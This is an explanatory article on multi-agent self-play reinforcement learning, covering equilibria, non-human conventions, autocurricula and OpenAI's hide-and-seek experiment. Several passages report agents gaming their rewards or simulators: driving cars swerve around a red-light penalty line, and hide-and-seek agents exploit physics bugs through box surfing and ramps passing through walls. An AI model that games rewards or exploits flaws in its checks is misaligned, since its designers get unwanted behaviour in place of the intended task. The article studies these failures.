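# Non-human equilibria and reward misspecification in multi-agent self-play

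## What is self-play, and what is an equilibrium between learning agents?

Self-play trains a program to act among other agents by having it practise with copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and chess, and researchers now use it to train simulated drivers.

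Self-play also fails in two characteristic ways. Agents that have only played with one another can settle into a *non-human equilibrium*, a stable pattern of play that people do not share. They can also collect reward for behaviour that nobody wanted, because the designers misspecified the reward. The two failures can look alike, as when a car drives on the wrong side of the road, but they have different causes, and telling them apart takes a little game theory.

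### One learner, then several

At each moment an agent finds itself in a *state* $s$, takes an *action* $a$, receives a *reward* $r$ and lands in a new state, partly by chance. For a simulated car, the state is the layout of the road and the position and speed of everything on it. The action is a setting of steering and acceleration, and the reward might be 1 for arriving and −1 for a crash. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *expected return*, the average total of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

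$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

An agent alone in a fixed environment has a policy that does at least as well as every other from every state, and this policy never needs to choose actions at random. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman pointed out that often no policy does at least as well as every other once other agents pursue their own goals, because a policy's performance then depends on which agents it faces.

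Littman's replacement was the *Markov game*, borrowed from game theory. It keeps the states but gives each of $n$ agents its own actions and reward. The next state, which has probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and each agent's reward, $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, both depend on the current state and every agent's action. Agent $i$ tries to maximise its own expected return. In many applications each agent sees only part of the state, as a driver does at a blind corner, and its policy has to work from that partial view.

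A game is *zero-sum* if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so that one player's gain is another's loss. Chess is an example. Driving is instead a *mixed-motive* game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Drivers have their own destinations and get in each other's way, but they all want to avoid a collision.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

Write $\pi_i$ for agent $i$'s policy, $\pi_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $u_i$ for the expected return agent $i$ gets when they all play. Now hold the others fixed. A *best response* is any policy that earns the most possible against them, or in the notation that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) use in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*,

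$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies $(\pi_1^*, \dots, \pi_n^*)$ in which each is a best response to the rest:

$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i.$$

At an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. This does not guarantee a good outcome. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects serve two years each if both deny the crime and seven each if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor serves one year and the other serves eight. Confessing is the best response to either choice, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess and serve seven years.

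Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise. The proof uses a rule that takes a randomised strategy for each player and shifts probability towards any action that would do better than that player's current mix. A theorem from topology guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. That set is an equilibrium because no player has an action that would do better than their current mix. The proof does not show how many equilibria a game has or how to find one. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable for general Markov games.

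### Two small games

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ, and the mismatcher gets the opposite. The table lists the matcher's payoff first.

| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Matcher: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because in every cell the loser would have won by turning the coin over. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability $q$, heads earns the matcher $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ on average, and tails earns $1 - 2q$. When $q$ is 0.6, heads is worth 0.2 and tails −0.2, so the matcher's best response is heads every time. But against a matcher who always shows heads, the mismatcher should always show tails, so 0.6 was not a best response. The same reasoning rules out every value of $q$ except ½,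 where heads and tails both earn the matcher 0. By symmetry, the matcher must also show heads half the time. This is the only equilibrium, and both players expect 0 from it, though learning agents may cycle around it without ever converging.

Players also need to randomise in bigger games, such as Littman's soccer game on a four-by-five grid, where a defender who can predict the attacker can block it forever. A policy trained with ordinary Q-learning, a single-agent method that produces deterministic policies, won 76.3% of its games against a hand-written opponent. When Littman froze that policy and trained a challenger to beat it, the policy won no games. Two policies trained with a variant of Q-learning that computes the safest mix of actions in each state won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their own challengers. A policy's *exploitability* is how much an opponent trained specifically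 to beat it can gain against it, and this can be high even when the policy has a good record against other opponents.

The two players are now driving toward each other on a narrow road, and each keeps left or right. *Convention for One* (2026) describes this game with payoffs from the philosopher David Lewis's account of conventions, in which each player gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not.

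| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each driver's best response is to keep to the same side as the other. So there are two pure equilibria, both keeping right or both keeping left. Both drivers get 1 in either, and the table doesn't show which to choose. In a third equilibrium, both drivers toss a coin, but they average only ½ each. This equilibrium is also unstable, because if one driver becomes even slightly more likely to keep right, the other does better by always keeping right. Nash included nearly the same game with a more realistic −10 for a mismatch, in which coin-tossing drivers average −4.5.

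When a situation has several equilibria, people settle on one by *convention*, which Young defines as the equilibrium that everyone expects. Young (1996) argued in *The Economics of Convention* that conventions can grow out of accumulated precedent, and used the side of the road people drive on in Europe as an example. A newcomer cannot deduce the correct side from the road or the car.

An equilibrium strategy in the road game also works only if the other driver follows the same equilibrium. A driver from the left-keeping equilibrium and one from the right-keeping equilibrium will crash, even if each plays its own part perfectly. In two-player zero-sum games, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, which is part of why these strategies are safe to play against strangers.

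### The self-play loop

Self-play in its plainest form runs as follows.

1. Start with a policy, usually a neural network with random parameters.
2. Put a copy of it in every seat of the game.
3. Play many games, each copy acting on its own observations, and record what each one saw, did and earned.
4. Adjust the parameters so that actions with high returns become more likely.
5. Replace the copies with the updated policy and return to step 2.

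Self-play can use very large amounts of simulated experience. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 650,000 parameters for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The network controlled every road user in each traffic scene, up to 32 at a time. *CounterPlay* (2026) notes that one policy usually drives every car. The traffic that the policy trains on therefore changes along with its own behaviour.

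In the road game, the network's random initial parameters can determine which side every copy ends up on. Suppose the network starts out keeping right 52% of the time. Keeping right then earns 0.52 on average and keeping left earns 0.48, so step 4 shifts the policy toward keeping right. This raises the average reward for keeping right in the next round, and eventually every copy keeps right. If the network had started at 48%, every copy would have ended up keeping left. Both runs end with a perfect score, and in both, each copy is a best response to the others, so there is nothing left for training to correct.

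Designers can choose which versions of the policy control the other players. What Zhang and colleagues call vanilla self-play uses only the latest version. Fictitious self-play samples at random from all earlier versions, and δ-uniform self-play samples from a recent slice of them, whose length is set by δ. Training with older versions makes the policy more robust in games like rock-paper-scissors, where a policy that beats the latest version may lose to an earlier one.

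Self-play often appears together with *independent learning*, a different idea in which each player updates its own policy from its own feedback and treats the effect of the others as part of the environment, as Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) describe it in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*. Averaged over the others' current behavior, each player's task is an ordinary single-agent problem, but it changes whenever the others learn. Littman trained some of the soccer agents against a learner of identical design that kept its own table of values. This was independent learning but not self-play, because neither player was a copy of the other. Separate learners can develop different roles, whereas copies of one policy behave differently only when they observe different things. The distinction is less clear in practice because self-play often uses a single-agent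 algorithm. Once the program has drawn an opponent, the learner can treat it as part of the environment, as *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of agents for the video game StarCraft II, explains.

Training against a *varied population* replaces the copies with a pool of different policies. AlphaStar, another StarCraft II program, kept a growing league of diverse agents that played each other. A more methodical procedure, the double oracle, finds the equilibrium among the policies already in the pool, adds a best response to it, and repeats. In Zhang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors example, the pool starts with rock, and the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so scissors is added next. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no strategy beats it. Vanilla self-play on the same game can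 cycle through the moves without settling.

However, the double oracle does not help in the road game. If it starts with a policy that keeps right, the best response is also to keep right, so it stops at once with a pool of right-keepers. A population helps with conventions only if its designer finds a way to include different conventions in it.

### Rewards that prefer the wrong thing, and rewards that do not care

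The discussion so far takes the reward as given. A reward is *misspecified* if it ranks some unwanted behaviour above the behaviour its designer wanted. More training on such a reward only makes the agent better at the unwanted behaviour. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and penalised them for crossing a line at each red light. The line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so some of the trained cars swung into the oncoming lane, drove around the line and continued without waiting or being penalised.

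A reward is *underspecified* if several behaviours satisfy it equally and only some of them are acceptable. Cornelisse and colleagues gave their cars 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. A car that arrives in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road earns the same 1 as a car that drives properly, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages these habits. The two faults are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, though, because discounting favours whichever behaviour reaches the goal sooner. If driving on the wrong side of the road is quicker, it earns a higher discounted return than driving properly.

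Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the non-human conventions that self-play produces to underspecification. This is right, but the road game suggests a qualification. Its payoffs include everything the drivers care about, since they don't mind which side they use. The payoffs omit which side other people drive on, which matters only once the policy has to share the road with them. A designer could add a bonus for keeping right, but would first need to know which side people drive on in the country where the policy will be used.

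### Unfamiliar play and unwanted play

A pattern of play is *unrecognised by humans* if people do not play that way and may not understand it. It is *not endorsed by humans* if people who understood it would object. A pattern can have either property without the other.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy without showing it any human games. It beat top human players with an average score of 78%, after a correction for luck. If those opponents found some of its habits strange, the habits did not make it a worse player, so nobody has a reason to train them away. The swerve around the red light is the opposite case, because any driver would recognise it but hardly any would defend it.

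A policy of driving on the left is harder to classify. People in Britain would endorse it but people in Tartu would not, so the policy alone is not enough to classify it.

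## How does playing against copies of itself give an agent a curriculum?

A policy learns most from games that it could have either won or lost. If it always wins or always loses, whatever it does, the results give almost no information about which of its actions were good. Self-play avoids both extremes without anybody choosing the opponents, because a copy of a policy is exactly as strong as the policy.

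### Why an equal opponent helps

Many self-play agents learn by a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the policy's average from the same position, and less likely if it turned out worse. The difference from that average is the action's *advantage*. Suppose a win pays 1, a loss pays 0, and the policy wins with probability $p$. Its average is then $p$, so a win comes out $1-p$ above average and a loss comes out $p$ below. The mean square of these surprises is

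$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p),$$

which peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is ½. Against an opponent that the policy beats 99% of the time it is about 0.01, which leaves training very little to work with.

An even match doesn't guarantee that there is something to learn. If both players in matching pennies choose by tossing a fair coin, each wins half the time, but heads and tails have the same expected payoff, so the variation in results is just noise.

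*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compared training opponents in a four-player card game won by the first player to shed all their cards. One policy trained against its current self, one against earlier versions of itself, and one against a fixed rule-based player, for 320,000 games each. All three were then tested against the rule-based player, where an equally good player would win 25% of games. The policy trained against its current self won 43.5%, the one trained against earlier versions won 40.6%, and the one trained against the rule-based player won only 37.8%. Patwa suggests that the fixed player kept leading games into the same few situations, and that earlier versions made mistakes the policy could already exploit.

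The result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test games, so the gap between current and earlier versions could easily be chance. The policy playing itself also collected training examples from all four seats, while the one facing the rule-based player collected them from only one, so some of the self-play policy's lead may come from having more data.

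### Each solution sets the next problem

Matched opponents explain why learning continues, but not why it should produce new behaviour. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* and coined the word *autocurriculum* for it. They begin with a single player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns the puzzle into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

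Leibo and colleagues define an autocurriculum as a sequence of challenges that agents generate by adapting to one another. A challenge is a change in how well a policy does compared with its alternatives. When one player switches strategy, the other's best response changes too, and a policy that training had no reason to alter now does poorly. The second player has to learn the new best response, which may in turn make the first player's strategy worse. Leibo and colleagues call the result "exploration by exploitation". Each player pursues reward without setting out to try new things, but ends up trying them because the other's learning keeps changing which strategies earn reward.

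Researchers who want more capable agents need ever more varied environments to train them in, and building these by hand is slow. "Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" (Leibo et al., 2019) calls this the "problem problem". It proposes that agents set problems for one another, so that they would need fewer hand-built environments.

The definition doesn't require the challenges to get harder, and in rock-paper-scissors they can repeat. Leibo and colleagues argue that games with a huge number of possible strategies are more promising, and cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go through self-play. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences known to human experts, and later dropped some for its own variations.

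### The hide-and-seek experiment

The best-known demonstration is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), from later the same year. It used a game of hide-and-seek built in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The arena held one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed, immovable walls. Agents could move, grab nearby objects, or lock objects in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. They saw other agents and objects only within a 135-degree cone in front of them, and only if nothing blocked the view.

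Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. After that, every hider received 1 while they were all out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square lost 10. The reward had no term for touching a box or a ramp.

One network controlled all the agents on both teams, with an input that identified each agent's role. Baker and colleagues trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. If $l_t$ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the action's estimated advantage, PPO maximises

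$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(l_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(l_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

With $\epsilon$ set to 0.2, the objective gives no further benefit for making a good action more likely once its probability has risen by a fifth. The discount factor was 0.998, so a reward 100 steps away still counted for about 82% of its value. This gave hiders an incentive to spend the preparation phase on work that would earn reward much later.

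A second network, the value function, estimated the average return from each position so that training could compute advantages. Its input covered the whole arena, including everything hidden from the agents, and it ran only during training. A hider behind a box cannot tell whether a seeker is about to come round the corner. If the value function lacked that information too, it would not predict the hider's loss, and the update would penalise whatever the hider had just done. With a value function limited to the agents' own view, and the same computing budget, training never got beyond the third of the six stages below.

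| Stage | Side that changed | New strategy | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders | Move boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | Bring a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
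| Box surfing | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building | About 458 million |

Baker and colleagues give the counts up to box surfing, and the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

The ramps were in the arena from the first episode, but seekers had little use for them until hiders began shutting themselves in forts. Once seekers used ramps to get in, leaving a ramp unguarded became a risk for the hiders. Leibo and colleagues described this mechanism. The hide-and-seek researchers expected new strategies to stop at ramp defence, which seemed to deprive the seekers of their only tool, but another one appeared after a further 270 million episodes.

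Average reward was a poor measure of this progress. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. In self-play, a falling score can mean an agent is getting worse or its opponent is getting better. The researchers therefore also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

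"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" also tested a method without opponents, which rewarded agents for reaching states they had rarely visited. A lone agent moved the boxes a lot when the method tracked only box positions, but agents moved them much less when it tracked everything that hide-and-seek agents observe. A designer using this method has to specify which features are interesting, whereas in hide-and-seek the opponents' behaviour gave agents a reason to use boxes and ramps.

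### What the progress depended on

The six stages depended heavily on scale and on the layout of the arena, so a similar game with an equally simple reward might not produce them.

The default batch for updating the network contained 64,000 ten-step chunks of play. With this batch size, agents in the experiments on scale reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours. Halving the batch barely changed the number of episodes needed, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000, agents did not reach ramp defence within the episode limit. This is probably because few games contain a successful use of a new tool, so in a small batch their effect is lost in the noise from all the other games. Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019) reports that training to surf defence took three to four days on 16 GPUs and 4,000 CPUs.

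Randomising the arena also mattered. Baker and colleagues say that fewer stages emerged as they removed randomness, but in their results stages were lost only when the walls were removed. With walls, all six stages still appeared with one agent per team, even when the number and shape of the boxes were also fixed. Without walls, the full range of team sizes and boxes produced four stages, and teams of one produced only two. In most of the two-stage cases, hiders ran away with a box as a moving shield. One explanation is that walls make forts easy to build, since a hider in a room needs only enough boxes to block the doors. In an open arena, carrying a shield may work well enough that training never finds anything better, in which case the seekers never face the problem that ramps solve.

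Four stages emerged in a simpler arena with one fixed room whose doors moved between episodes. Agents could not lock ramps there, so the hiders dragged the ramp into the room before blocking the doors.

### Teamwork from a shared reward

The whole team lost reward if any hider was visible, so each hider had a reason to protect the others. The agents could not send messages and each acted on its own observations, but hiders often fetched separate boxes and brought them to the same building site. In the one-room arena, a hider dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate while the teammate was bringing in the ramp.

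Baker and colleagues measured this division of labour once hiders had learned to lock boxes against surfing. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes in the preparation phase than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These gains are far from proportional to team size. Three hiders, each working as fast as a single hider, would have locked three times as many boxes if enough were available. The shortfall could be due to poor coordination or a shortage of boxes left to lock, but we can't tell which from these figures.

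### Discoveries and faults

In early versions of the game the floor had no edge, so hiders could win by running away. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected solutions, describes hiders using their head start to grab a wall and run backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's account, says hiders did this with a box, and only in rare cases. The researchers enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

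Hiders also found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp, at the right angle, launched them into the air. Yi Wu, one of the researchers, told Synced that the team discovered such behaviour by watching the agents play, and then tried to fix the physics.

Box surfing has a similar cause. The simulator applies an agent's movement force even when the agent isn't touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grips it can move itself and the box together. A person standing on a crate cannot do this. Yet the researchers treated the vanishing ramps as a bug and box surfing as a stage of progress.

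The purpose of the simulator determines whether such a trick is a discovery or a fault. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, placed a stone on the fifth line in a position where players learn to use only the third or fourth. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver of DeepMind recalls Go players wondering whether the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and players have since adopted the idea. The program used the actual rules of Go, so a surprising move that won was a good move.

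The hide-and-seek simulator, by contrast, stands in for a physical world. Box surfing is an ingenious way to win inside it, but Baker and colleagues wanted physically grounded skills that matter to people, and box surfing would fail on a real floor. By this standard the last two stages count for less than the first four, because the seekers exploited a flaw in the physics and the hiders then spent tens of millions of episodes learning to defend against it. Competition drives agents towards whatever works in the simulator, whether or not it would also work outside.

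Box surfing exploits a faulty environment rather than a misspecified reward, since the designers did want seekers to find hiders. Dharna and colleagues make the same distinction, but they admit that endless running fits either group, because the researchers changed both the reward and the arena to stop it. The distinction still helps designers decide whether to repair the reward or the simulator first.

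In one variant of the game, the hiders had to protect 50 food pellets from the seekers, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around the food. Instead, two hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, and a third followed with a box to help wall them in. The strategy was a surprise, but it exploited no flaw in the physics and solved the problem within the rules, arguably better than the fort would have.

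### How far the skills carried over

Moving boxes, climbing ramps and building shelters look like general abilities. To test whether they are, Baker and colleagues gave trained agents some further training on each of five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and agents pretrained to seek out rarely visited states.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the agents starting from scratch and the agents trained on rare states on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking four boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents trained on rare states at remembering how many boxes had moved out of sight to each side. In building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final score as the agents starting from scratch but took slightly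 longer. This is the most informative result, because hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes.

Progress through the stages didn't reliably help either. Agents from the final stage did 20% better than those from the first stage at locking a box and returning. On the two building tasks, agents that had not yet learned to use any tools did about as well as the later ones. Agents counted hidden boxes best in the first stage and then lost the ability.

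OpenAI concluded in its post that the agents could place objects precisely to build a shelter in hide-and-seek but could not use this skill elsewhere without a lot of retraining. The researchers believe this is because the network's representations of different skills are entangled. The computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to reproduce the way people and higher animals solve new problems. On these results, hide-and-seek fitted agents to a niche, since the autocurriculum made them much better at that game but only a little better at anything else.

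### The same game with pretrained agents

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents that already had knowledge of ramps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a large pretrained model, played both the single hider and the single seeker. The hider prepared the arena, and then the seeker took its turn. Each saw only first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each agent reviewed its own play and added lessons to a written playbook for its role. The playbook started empty and was passed to the agent playing that role in the next round.

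Hiders were building shelters by round 4, after at most 20 games, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10, after at most 50. In 2019, the same behaviors took about 25 million and 100 million games. Chi and colleagues caution against treating this difference as a measure of relative efficiency, because the 2019 agents started with random networks and had to learn how objects move, whereas their own agents started with general knowledge of tools and space. That knowledge may even include the 2019 experiment, which received wide coverage.

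The opponent's contribution is also unclear. Chi and colleagues used the same procedure in four other worlds, none of which set agents against each other, and scores rose within four rounds in those as well. For instance, two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge cut their time from 71 seconds to 41. Repeated practice with written notes was enough to improve results in those worlds, so the hide-and-seek run doesn't show that competition caused the improvement there. A comparison with seekers that faced a fixed set of shelters would help show whether it did.

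## What makes learning hard when several agents learn at once?

In hide-and-seek, each team's progress gave its opponents something new to learn and made some of what they had already learned outdated. The second effect is due to *non-stationarity*, which means that an agent's environment changes as the other agents learn. Agents that share a reward also face the problem of *credit assignment*, working out which action by which agent earned the reward. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists both among the main challenges of training teams.

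### When the environment is other learners

Take one agent, $i$, and treat everyone else as part of its environment. If it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$, its chance of landing in state $s'$ is an average over whatever the others might do:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, and for simplicity every agent sees the whole state. The rules of the game, $P$, stay fixed throughout training, but the policies $\pi_j$ change, so the left-hand side changes every time another agent updates its policy.

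Suppose two simulated cars reach a junction together. Early in training, the second car pulls out half the time, so the first car crashes half the times it pulls out. If crossing safely earns a reward of 1 and crashing earns −1, pulling out is worth 0 on average to the first car. Later, the second car has learned to give way and pulls out only 5% of the time. Pulling out is now worth 0.9 on average to the first car, though the junction hasn't changed.

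This makes old experience misleading. Many Q-learning programs keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past states, actions, rewards and next states that they sample repeatedly. This is safe for an agent alone in a fixed environment, because old records still represent what happens there. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that old records stop being representative once other agents change their policies. If half of the car's records date from early in training and half from late, their combined crash rate is 27.5%, and the car estimates the value of pulling out at 0.45. If waiting is worth 0.6, the car will wait when it should go. Discarding the old records would correct the estimate but leave the car with less data to learn from.

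Non-stationarity is a different problem from the one in the road game, where learners may settle on either side of the road. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, treat the instability as a problem with the learning algorithm and the existence of several equilibria as a problem with the game. An algorithm that fully solved non-stationarity would reliably get agents to an equilibrium, but it might still be a bad one, or one that people don't use.

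### Circling an equilibrium in matching pennies

Even in matching pennies, two sensible learners can fail to reach the equilibrium. Let $x$ be the matcher's probability of showing heads minus one half, and $y$ the same for the mismatcher, so that the equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. The matcher's expected payoff is $4xy$ and the mismatcher's is $-4xy$. Each player now repeatedly adjusts its own probability in the direction that raises its own payoff. The slope is $4y$ for the matcher and $-4x$ for the mismatcher, so with a step size of 0.05 the new values are

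$$x' = x + 0.2y, \qquad y' = y - 0.2x.$$

Squaring and adding them gives the new squared distance from the equilibrium. The cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + 0.2^2)(x^2 + y^2) = 1.04\,(x^2 + y^2).$$

The players move further from the equilibrium at every step. If the matcher starts by showing heads 60% of the time and the mismatcher 50%, after 80 steps they have circled the equilibrium about two and a half times and the matcher shows heads only 2% of the time. Each step would have raised the player's payoff if the opponent had kept the same strategy. Smaller steps slow the outward drift, but even with infinitely small steps the players would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

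Adding a pull of strength 1 towards one half to each player's slope changes the matcher's update to $x' = x + 0.05(4y - x) = 0.95x + 0.2y$ and the mismatcher's to $y' = 0.95y - 0.2x$. The squared distance from the equilibrium is then multiplied by $0.95^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.9425$ at each step, so play converges. From the same start, the players are within 0.01 of the equilibrium after 80 steps.

The pull here is towards the equilibrium, which helps. If it drew the matcher towards 84% heads instead, play would still converge, but the matcher would settle at 52% heads and the mismatcher at 42%. Pulling agents towards human play, a remedy for non-human conventions, also trades some accuracy for stability.

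### How much cycling do real games contain?

The same problem is starker in rock-paper-scissors. Each new policy beats the one before it, but after three rounds the learner is back where it began.

The opposite extreme is a *transitive* game, where if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In such a game, an agent that beats its own latest version has improved, so plain self-play is enough. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people enjoy lie between the extremes and share a shape. If strategies are arranged by strength from bottom to top, and the width at each height shows how much cycling there is among strategies of that strength, the shape resembles a spinning top. It is narrow at the ends because there are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone, and wide in the middle because many mediocre styles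 beat one another in circles.

As part of their argument, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long cycles of strategies exist. In a long game, two players can use their early moves to encode identity numbers. They then look up the pair in an agreed table that lists who should win, and play the rest of the game to produce that result. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including one huge cycle. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits of such signalling, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody plays Go this way, so the proof doesn't show that training will fall into such cycles.

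The rest of the evidence comes from sampling, since tic-tac-toe alone has more than $10^{567}$ distinct strategies. For each game, the researchers built roughly 1,000 players from standard search algorithms, varying how far ahead they looked and including some that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium mix of all these players, removed the players in it as the first cluster, and repeated the process on the rest. A large cluster means that many styles counter one another at that level. In the real games, the clusters were largest at middling strength, but in Blotto, a game theorists use to study how to divide forces between battlefields, they kept growing as strength increased.

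*JiangJun* (2023), a study of xiangqi (Chinese chess), found the same bulge in the middle across more than 10,000 games from an online platform. This is useful support because it comes from recorded games rather than from search programs built for the purpose.

The shape suggests how many opponents a learner needs. If rock, paper and scissors are the only strategies at one level of a larger game, a learner that trains against rock alone can succeed by switching to paper, which is no stronger overall. A learner that has to beat all three needs a strategy from a higher level. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this with a procedure that started with a group of the weakest players in the sample and repeatedly replaced the group's oldest member with the weakest player that beat the whole group on average. Small groups kept cycling. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, almost all runs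 reached the best strategy. A group of one was enough in a purely transitive game, but no group size was enough in a purely cyclic one.

These learners only picked from ready-made strategies, so the critical sizes don't transfer to neural networks. Calculating the right size for a game like Go would also require searching the entire game, which is impractical. The experiment still explains why training against a varied group works, and why it matters less for a program that starts from strong play, where the top is narrower.

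### Averages, old opponents and leagues

The oldest remedy for cycling is *fictitious play*, in which each player plays the best response to the average of its opponent's past moves. Suppose two players using this rule play rock-paper-scissors, both start with rock, and both switch only when another move is strictly better. They then play paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. The players never settle on one move, but each switch changes the averages less as the number of rounds grows. After 64 rounds, each has played rock 28 times, paper 15 times and scissors 21 times. An opponent who knew these frequencies could gain only about 0.11 per round (7/64) by always playing paper. In two-player zero-sum games, the averages converge to an equilibrium.

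The guarantee covers the average strategy, not the latest one, which in this example is always a single predictable move. Averaging is also awkward for neural networks, because a network with averaged parameters doesn't behave like an average of the original networks. Many programs therefore save old versions of the policy and train partly against them. This approximates averaging, because the latest policy has to keep beating earlier versions, but most of these programs still deploy the latest policy and so lose the formal guarantee.

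*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, chooses opponents more systematically by adapting the double oracle procedure to games too large for computing exact best responses. The policies in the pool play one another, and a table of their average results stands in for the full game. Reinforcement learning then trains each new policy against a mix of the pool's policies computed from that table. Training gives only an approximate best response, so the pool can miss a strategy that would beat it. The table also grows quickly, since 100 policies make 4,950 pairs.

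AlphaStar's league trained several kinds of agent together, each learning to beat different parts of the league. Some of them, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the others. Czarnecki and colleagues interpret this design as an attempt to cover the styles of play around the league's current strength, so that a policy has to be better, not just different, to beat them all. An exploiter doesn't need general skill at the game if it can find a narrow trick that beats its target. That makes exploiters useful training opponents, but there is a danger that the main agents will learn equally narrow tricks.

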